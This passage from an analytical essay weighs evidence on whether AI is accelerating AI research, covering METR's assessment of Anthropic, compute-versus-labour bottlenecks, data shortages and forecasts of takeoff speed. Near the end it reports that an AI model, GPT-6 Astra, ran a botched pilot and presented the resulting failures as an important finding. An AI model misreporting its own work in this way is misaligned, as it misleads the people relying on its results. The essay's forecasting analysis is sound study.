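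Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Automating 90 per cent of the work would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99 per cent would make it a hundred times as fast. Most of the gain would therefore come from automating the last few tasks.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks those last tasks will stay with people for a long time. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to write down as a task, leaving them the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan also notes that full autonomy, the highest level on Anthropic's scale, was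 still at 0 per cent.

Surveys of productivity are weak evidence. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report criticised the staff survey for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. Earlier METR research found that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

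Chan and colleagues also give more direct evidence. When Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers, Claude models from 2025 did better about half the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. That suggests OpenAI finds the models' work valuable, although it measures the research's inputs, not its results. They add that GPT-6 still fails at some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve within hours or days.

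The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

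METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speedup, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

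Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which called it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

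A doubled pace of progress doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing more than threefold. Progress could accelerate while staff and chips are growing this fast, but still fade if that growth stopped.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of progress from its tendency to amplify itself. Burtsev measures that tendency with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder that research has become. Above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones. Spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the number, so progress can be fast even when the number is below 1. A laboratory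 just above 1 may at first look the same as one that is speeding up without amplifying its own progress.

Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose there are only two, and each improvement at one leads on average to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. By Burtsev's argument, someone measuring only Anthropic could miss an acceleration that the whole field was sustaining.

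### The sceptical case

Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, expects rapid progress but no intelligence explosion soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If their other figures are right, his estimate would mean that one more point of capability now raises research productivity by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. That is far below their rough figure of 9 per cent, but it overlaps with the 2 to 4 per cent that METR's survey would give.

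Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's supporting arguments. OpenAI's data show that AI can still automate only short stretches of research. Each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, while keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. There was also no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

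METR's results, published six weeks later, weaken the last of these points, at least for Anthropic and for tasks with clear answers. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is near, but they accept that progress has accelerated. According to Smith, they argue that each unit of progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

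An explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, because the growth equation already accounts for that. In the toy model's explosive case, each doubling takes 50 per cent more papers than the last. To rule out an explosion, sceptics have to show that difficulty rises faster than research effort would if AI did the work, and the resources that progress takes today don't measure that. Today, doubling AI's efficiency raises research effort by much less than double, since much of the budget goes to salaries. If AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency would double the effort, at least on Chan and colleagues' assumptions. The feedback loop that Naam measures is therefore weaker than the one full automation would create, though how much weaker depends on whether research can progress without more people and more compute.

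Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect full automation soon. As Smith reports, Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI struggled to add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved one of the field's most famous open problems in 88 hours in 2026. In both subjects, an AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and it benefits from persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas.

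The comparison is strong for tasks such as speeding up a program but weaker for choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment, because the answer may take weeks of computing and depend on many other choices. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration first because of this same difference.

### Millions of researchers at once

Naam's follow-up essay argues that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. The economist Philip Trammell develops a related objection in *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026), which Chan and colleagues cite among the main uncertainties in their model. Economists tested the growth equation on fields that grew by a few per cent a year, so it may not hold for a workforce that grows thousands of times larger within months. Taken literally, the equation implies that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress instantly,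 which is impossible because some problems can't be solved until others have been.

The equation can fail badly when we apply the estimated λ to Chan and colleagues' own workforce, which grows 10,000-fold, from 2,000 researchers to 20 million. With λ at 1.40, progress would become about 400,000 times faster, and a laboratory would make a year's progress every 80 seconds. With λ at 0.5, progress would become only 100 times faster, and a year's progress would take three and a half days. Nobody has observed an increase close to this size, so we have no data to determine which value would apply. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by starting at today's pace, but the research effort in their model still grows about 370-fold before progress is ten times faster.

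One reply is that a low λ slows the acceleration without stopping it. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed at 1.39, the tenfold speedup would take 44 months instead of 17.

AI researchers could work faster as well as in greater numbers, which would help with steps that have to happen one after another. Patel says today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed. An AI that kept this up day and night would get through 42 forty-hour weeks of human work in a week, but it would still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

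A firm limit on parallel work would hinder acceleration more than a low λ would. Once every useful line of research had as many AIs as it could use, adding more would achieve nothing. λ would then fall towards zero, lowering r however easy the remaining ideas were to find. After that, progress could accelerate only if the AIs got smarter or faster, or if their discoveries opened up new problems that many AIs could work on at once.

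## Whether research would run short of hardware for experiments

In the calculations for a software intelligence explosion, research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers. But those researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If the amount of hardware stayed fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, giving the laboratory 900 times as much thinking. The main conclusion was that limited compute for experiments would probably hold progress back. Experiments already take most of a leading laboratory's research compute. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*,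 is that testing whether a new algorithm works well at large scale takes a lot of compute.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as oil can for gas in heating a town. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. For example, a taxi firm with ten cars gains almost nothing by hiring a thousandth driver.

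Thinking could substitute for compute in AI research if researchers can learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as from ten careless ones. But if every idea, however clever, needs a large test run before anyone knows whether it works, the two are complements.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with a σ below 1 are complements. The usual formula keeps σ constant:

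E = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is the labour of human and AI researchers, each measured relative to its level today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labour. The table shows how research effort changes if a is 0.5 and labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| Labour | Research effort if σ = 0.71 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
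|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 250,500 |

A thousand times as many researchers would raise research effort to 266 times today's level if labour and compute are substitutes, but to less than five times if they are complements. With complements, no number of researchers could raise effort above 5.7 times today's level, because ρ is negative when σ is below 1, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows and only the compute term remains.

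A ceiling on effort eventually stops progress from accelerating, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

The lower elasticity in the table comes from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, which estimated σ at about 0.7. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reports that economists' estimates imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. The ceiling rises steeply with σ, from 32 when σ is 0.83 to about 1,000 when σ is 0.91.

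### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the compute each company used.

The method assumes that companies keep their costs down. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more compute per employee, and the increase is larger the more easily it can replace thinking with computing. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the percentage rise in compute per employee is an estimate of σ.

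Measured this way, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured the input as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

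An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee, which implies a σ of 2. Now suppose its largest training run has also grown 100-fold. The laboratory can then run the same number of full-size experiments per employee as before, and each one costs ten times as much. Because that number did not fall when the price rose, the implied σ is zero.

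The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models, and spending figures can't show that. There is a statistical hint that they do, as the second version assumes. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

However, the second version has weaker data, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. The first version is also uncertain, because its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

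If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, as in the simpler calculations. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if research gets easier as software improves. But if research did get easier in this way, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Returns cut to a third

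Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, also worked out what happens between the two cases, when σ is exactly 1. There is then no ceiling, but compute and labour each have a fixed weight:

E = K^a × L^(1−a)

In a competitive market, the weight on compute should equal its share of the research budget. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute's share was 59 per cent. That share rises to about 75 per cent if the budget excludes staff who don't do research and includes stock given to employees and a wider range of research costs. Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds.

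With a weight of one-third on labour, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware raises research effort by only 26 per cent. The returns to adding AI researchers are a third of r, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would fade. Only the highest of the three 90 per cent intervals still extends above 1, to 1.07.

Even with faster recent progress, this calculation doesn't produce an explosion. OpenAI's research compute was growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. At those rates, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, r is about 0.96, or 0.32 after the adjustment. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho later guessed, r is about 2, or 0.67 after the adjustment.

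Some more recent forecasts leave this problem out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the speed of AI progress and the growth of research inputs. Progress kept accelerating on fixed hardware in 49 per cent of them. But the model includes only the compute used to run the AI researchers. If they also needed compute for experiments, the 49 per cent figure would be lower, perhaps by a lot.

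### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson thinks AI research could economise on hardware far more than a factory could. With abundant AI labour, a laboratory could generate better ideas, test them in smaller runs, design the tests more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and speed up all the code. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds, need few compute-heavy experiments. Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to work.

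He also notes that economists' estimates describe what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same kind, whereas AIs doing research would also get smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee at a laboratory were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. For these reasons he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

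Nobody has measured any of this, and the range leaves more room for a bottleneck than Davidson suggests. If compute and labour matter equally, as he assumes, a 1,000-fold increase in labour raises effort 32-fold if σ is 1 but only tenfold if it is 0.83. Yet he expects the exact value of σ to make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. If compute instead has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the most that extra labour can raise effort at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32-fold to 7.6-fold, which is lower than Davidson considers plausible.

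If a laboratory learned to get the same information from experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run 1,000 times as many. That would greatly speed up research, but in Whitfill and Wu's model a one-time gain doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

### Whether today's balance is special

All these ceilings are multiples of today's pace, so a low ceiling makes sense only if laboratories happen to have about the right balance of researchers and chips now. Suppose a laboratory had OpenAI's chips but only one slow researcher. With a σ of 0.71 and equal weights, the formula would also limit this laboratory to 5.7 times its current speed, however many researchers it added. Yet the real OpenAI is surely much more than six times as fast as that laboratory.

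The history of the field suggests that compute and researchers are not strong complements. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown roughly 100 million-fold, while the number of people working on leading AI systems has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, additional compute should be nearly worthless by now, but laboratories are spending more on it than ever.

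This is a good argument against applying the formula to raw compute, but it is much weaker against the version that uses full-size experiments. The largest training runs have also grown enormously, so the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run has changed much less than its compute. Laboratories pay very high prices for both researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is in great surplus now, and the calculation requires roughly that balance.

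### Whether small experiments are enough

Developers already use small training runs to predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions, but they also say small experiments could become less and less informative about what works as the leading models grow. They call the evidence on compute mixed.

Davidson notes that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-full-size experiments. Algorithms still kept improving. But the worldwide total may not matter much, because a leading laboratory could have maintained its own supply of fairly large experiments by raising its budget, and budgets did rise very fast. We therefore can't infer from this history how a laboratory would do if its compute stopped growing.

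Josephson thinks a key point in the debate is whether improvements in small models carry over to large ones. The evidence from past inventions favours the sceptics. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that nearly all the measured gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, so small tests would have greatly understated those methods' value.

Forethought has since partly conceded this point. Its 2026 article on data says that progress in algorithms might be only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the argument as suggestive and the evidence behind it as shaky.

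### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, not compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Better software would therefore increase both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment would no longer apply, because neither input would stay fixed.

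More efficient algorithms improve the largest training run as well as the experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments, each 1 per cent of the size of its largest run. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, each experiment produces a better model, but so does the largest run. The laboratory can still run only 100 experiments of that relative size. Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill and Wu, both conclude that efficiency gains alone don't remove the bottleneck if experiments have to keep pace with the leading models.

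Whether the shortage eases therefore depends on how similar the models used in experiments must be to the model researchers want to improve. If researchers can learn how to improve a very advanced model by training models as capable as today's, each experiment will need less and less computing power, and the shortage will ease. It won't ease if they have to experiment on something close to the advanced model.

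The AIs doing the research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Davidson mentions that, in principle, a huge number of AIs could replace an experiment's compute completely by reasoning through the calculations themselves, though he adds that this wouldn't be feasible in practice. It wouldn't save any hardware either, because the AIs run on chips, and a chip can do the arithmetic directly with far less computation.

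Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent despite limited compute, though he called these numbers very tentative. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute in less than a year without more hardware. Later estimates of how much past progress had depended on scale lower the chance further.

### Data as a second shortage

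Laboratories could also run short of training data. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer provide new data fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's rate.

In its 2026 article, Forethought argues that the quality of data is a bigger concern than the amount. The amount matters less because better software means getting the same ability from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. But developers have so far improved the quality of their data largely by drawing on what people already know. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

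Forethought also expects a shortage of material about new techniques. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it. An AI that needs many examples to learn anything could match human researchers on the old techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. It could generate its own teaching material, but this would take time and compute.

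Forethought thinks both problems would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose four successive improvements would have taken 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The total rises from 15 months to 22.5, but each step still takes half as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

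The conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same at each step. If the second step took twice as long as it otherwise would, the third four times and the fourth eight times, every step would take eight months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but nobody has yet trained an AI far enough above human level to check. Forethought's remedies also need chips, which are already scarce. When an AI thinks for a long time to write a better example, it uses chips that could have run an experiment.

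### Work that a computer can't check

The shortage of data is much less severe where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and parts of AI research. But in biology, where an AI would have to wait as long as a person for cells to grow, Chan and colleagues expect that progress might depend on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

An explosion could therefore be narrow at first, but Forethought expects AI's other abilities to catch up soon. It argues that a method of learning often works well in completely new areas, even though a trained model usually does badly outside the tasks it has practised. The same method produced systems that mastered chess and Go, and developers designed the Transformer for text but now use it for images and robots. If AI researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as people do, they could apply it to ordinary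 jobs with fairly little data. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience.

Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of such an explosion. This relies on first discovering the efficient method using tasks inside a data centre, and on companies agreeing to share their data, which many refuse to do today. Recordings of people at work also can't contain the results of experiments nobody has done, so fields such as drug development would still have to wait for laboratory tests.

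### Experiments that could settle the matter

Spending records from four companies will probably never settle how far thinking can replace compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each one improves an algorithm. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as the rest, that would be good evidence that an intelligence explosion could happen despite a shortage of compute. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing systematically which improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones.

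Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Asking managers is unlikely to be enough to estimate σ. With a compute weight of two-thirds, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by 26 per cent if σ is 1 and by 20 per cent if it is 0.5, and no manager could reliably judge that difference. With 100 times as many researchers, effort would rise 4.6-fold if σ is 1 but only 1.5-fold if it is 0.5. A laboratory cannot hire 100 times as many people for a test, but it could run 100 times as many agents on a small research problem while holding the compute for experiments fixed.

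Ordinary company data can't replace a controlled test. The Rundown AI reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's staff ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have made experiments easier to run, but OpenAI also had more compute by then, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that even a well-designed test can't show whether an improvement works at the scale of the leading models unless it is a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

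## How long the step from near-human to superhuman AI might take

Any estimate of how long a takeoff would last depends on how its start and end are defined. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counts an AI as human-level once it matches most experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar by defining superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people.

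### How the end points change the answer

A guess by Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of how much this choice matters: around the level of top experts, ten times as much compute improves AI by 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gets 1.5 times better for the same money, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. If Greenblatt's rate applied to effective compute and held across the whole human range, AI would gain 1.2 standard deviations a year.

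On a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is about 4.8 above. That gives the following windows:

| From | To | Today's pace | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | 1.4 years | 5.5 months | 1.7 months |
| Average person | Best of 1,000 | 2.6 years | 10 months | 3.1 months |
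| Average person | Best of a million | 4 years | 16 months | 4.8 months |
| Average person | Twice as far above average as the best of a million | 7.9 years | 32 months | 9.5 months |

The longest window is almost six times the shortest, although every row assumes the same rate of improvement. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events and still disagree about whether to call them a hard takeoff. The last row is the least reliable, because a scale based on differences between people may mean little at levels of ability that no person has reached.

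Other forecasts measure the share of human work that AI can do. Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, for example, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to 100 per cent. That period starts early and ends at about the point where AI matches people, so it leaves out the climb to superintelligence. Its start date depends on which work is counted. Going by Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for its own research and development in August 2026, the period would already have begun, but one software company's tasks are much easier to automate than most people's jobs.

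Whether we measure one field or all of them matters even more. If the step starts when AI matches an average person in any one field and ends when it beats everybody in every field, it has already lasted many decades, because computers learned to play chess in the twentieth century. If it starts only when AI has caught up with people in its weakest field, it may be very short, because AI will be far ahead in most other fields by then. For this reason, the essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* recommends asking narrower questions. "Superhuman" has a clear meaning in chess but is harder to define for remote work, which requires many soft skills that are hard to measure.

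### How long single fields took

Games have the best records. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, but took about another 49 years to become superhuman. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the same step in Go at more than 30 years, ending in 2017. AI Impacts also has estimates for draughts, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) cover a much more recent case, the strategy card game Slay the Spire.

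| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| Slay the Spire | Struggling to win | Winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty | 6 months |

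The rows cover different parts of the human range, which explains some of the spread. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the highest on record. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the best player would beat the beginner at odds of about 160,000 to one. Programs gained those 2,082 points at an average of 42 a year. At that rate, they would have needed nine years to get from the grandmaster threshold of 2,500 to the human record. Winning Slay the Spire at base difficulty, by contrast, is well short of the best human play.

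The range of human skill is also wider in some tasks than in others. People can study chess or Go for decades and keep improving, so experts end up far ahead of beginners. Practice probably helps less with naming the objects in a photograph.

The resources behind the programs matter at least as much. Progress in Go sped up abruptly once DeepMind put a large team on it, and the general-purpose models that beat Slay the Spire came from developers who spend tens of billions of dollars a year. The older games are therefore a poor guide to how many years AI will need in other fields today. They are better evidence that the human range can be wide and that progress doesn't stop at the top of it, since chess programs kept getting stronger for at least 11 years after they had overtaken every human player.

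### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky has long argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He thinks that on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, because their brains have the same parts. People tend to imagine a scale with the village idiot near the bottom and Einstein near the top. An AI that climbed Yudkowsky's scale at a steady speed would take years to reach the village idiot's level and would pass Einstein's soon afterwards.

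In 2013 Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to take "months or years, or days or seconds", as quoted in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

Chess seems to contradict Yudkowsky's argument, since programs spent almost no time below the human range and half a century inside it. His defenders can answer that chess ratings are designed to distinguish between people, so they magnify human differences. A chess program also isn't a general mind, so its slow progress may reflect the difficulty of writing chess programs more than the distance between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one.

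The argument from similar brains has a deeper problem. Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees relies on similar brains having very different abilities. If they can, the similarity between two human brains doesn't show that their abilities are close. Differences between species may be of another kind from differences within a species, but that needs its own argument.

The differences between people look large, at least in AI research. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which revises the AI Futures Model, estimates that the best researchers' judgement about which experiments to run is worth about four times as much as the median researcher's. An AI that started at the median level would have to improve substantially to match the best, although a laboratory working at ten times today's pace might get it there in a few months.

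Yudkowsky's scale from village idiot to Einstein is misleading mainly because it has only one dimension. An AI can surpass Einstein in one respect while remaining below the village idiot in another, and the models of 2026 come close to doing that.

### Major theorems and rejected office work

Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes four that hardly anyone alive could match. AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. It also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

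Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on ordinary tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, meeting about 82 per cent of the standard on average. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

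Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that in an earlier round GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having seen many examples of Epoch's graphics. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement.

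The score of zero tasks passed somewhat understates what AI can do. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates it. AI will always fail a test that leaves out the tasks it can do. An all-or-nothing standard also hides gradual progress.

Still, researchers outside Epoch have found the same weakness. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

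Benchmarks alone would show little of this. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored three points lower than Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch's general index rises by about 15 points a year, so if the software scale rises at a similar rate, Astra was only about ten weeks behind. The gap between proving a theorem and planning a sound experiment seems far bigger, but there is no common scale to measure it.

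Whether the takeoff window has opened depends on the definition of human-level AI. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" human-level, or "Jagged AGI". The window hasn't opened by Epoch's standard for employees, but it may already be closing in parts of mathematics.

This unevenness makes it more likely that the step from near-human to superhuman AI will be short. Suppose judgement is the last important ability that AI lacks, and that it improves steadily until it reaches the level of a good employee. The first system with judgement that good would also be far better than people at mathematics and programming, know more than any person, and work many times faster. There may be no period in which AI is about as good as people overall, even if every ability improves gradually. But judgement could take many years to reach that level, which would give outsiders a long time to get used to AI that is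 superhuman in some ways and poor in others.

### Three forecasts with different clocks

Davidson's 2023 forecast is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden published Forethought's forecast of what happens after AI takes over AI research. It starts with the scenario from Forethought's interviews, in which a laboratory replaces each researcher with 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast. It then estimates how many years of progress, at the recent pace, the laboratory could make in a short period with its hardware held fixed.

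The AI Futures Project starts earlier, with what it calls an Automated Coder. A leading company with this AI would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence comes after that.

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of human jobs by value | AI can do all of them | median about 3 years |
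| Forethought, 2025 | AI does all AI research | 3 or more years of progress at recent rates | about 60% within a year, 40% within four months |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI does all AI research | 10 or more years of progress at recent rates | about 20% within a year, 10% within four months |
| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* | Automated Coder | Top-expert level at virtually everything, then superintelligence | somewhat slower than in the model's earlier version, with less chance of a very fast takeoff |

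Davidson's first period ends roughly where Forethought's begins, so Davidson's could last three years and Forethought's a few months without contradiction.

Forethought defines its end point as an amount of progress. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Forethought uses a guess by Greenblatt to describe what six years of progress, or a millionfold increase in effective compute, would produce. A laboratory that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would be about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above the median expert, which most people would call superintelligence.

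### Where Forethought's percentages come from

Forethought's forecast depends most on how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden assume a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8 and each doubling equally likely. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, software alone has to advance by six years' worth to deliver three years of overall progress.

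If software progress kept its initial speed for a year, achieving three years of progress in that time would require a sixfold speed-up, which has a 60 per cent chance under the assumed range. Ten years of progress would require a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17 per cent chance. The full model, with its feedback loop and an eventual ceiling on software, gives 57 and 18 per cent. The headline figures therefore mostly reflect the assumption about initial speed, and the intelligence explosion itself hardly changes them.

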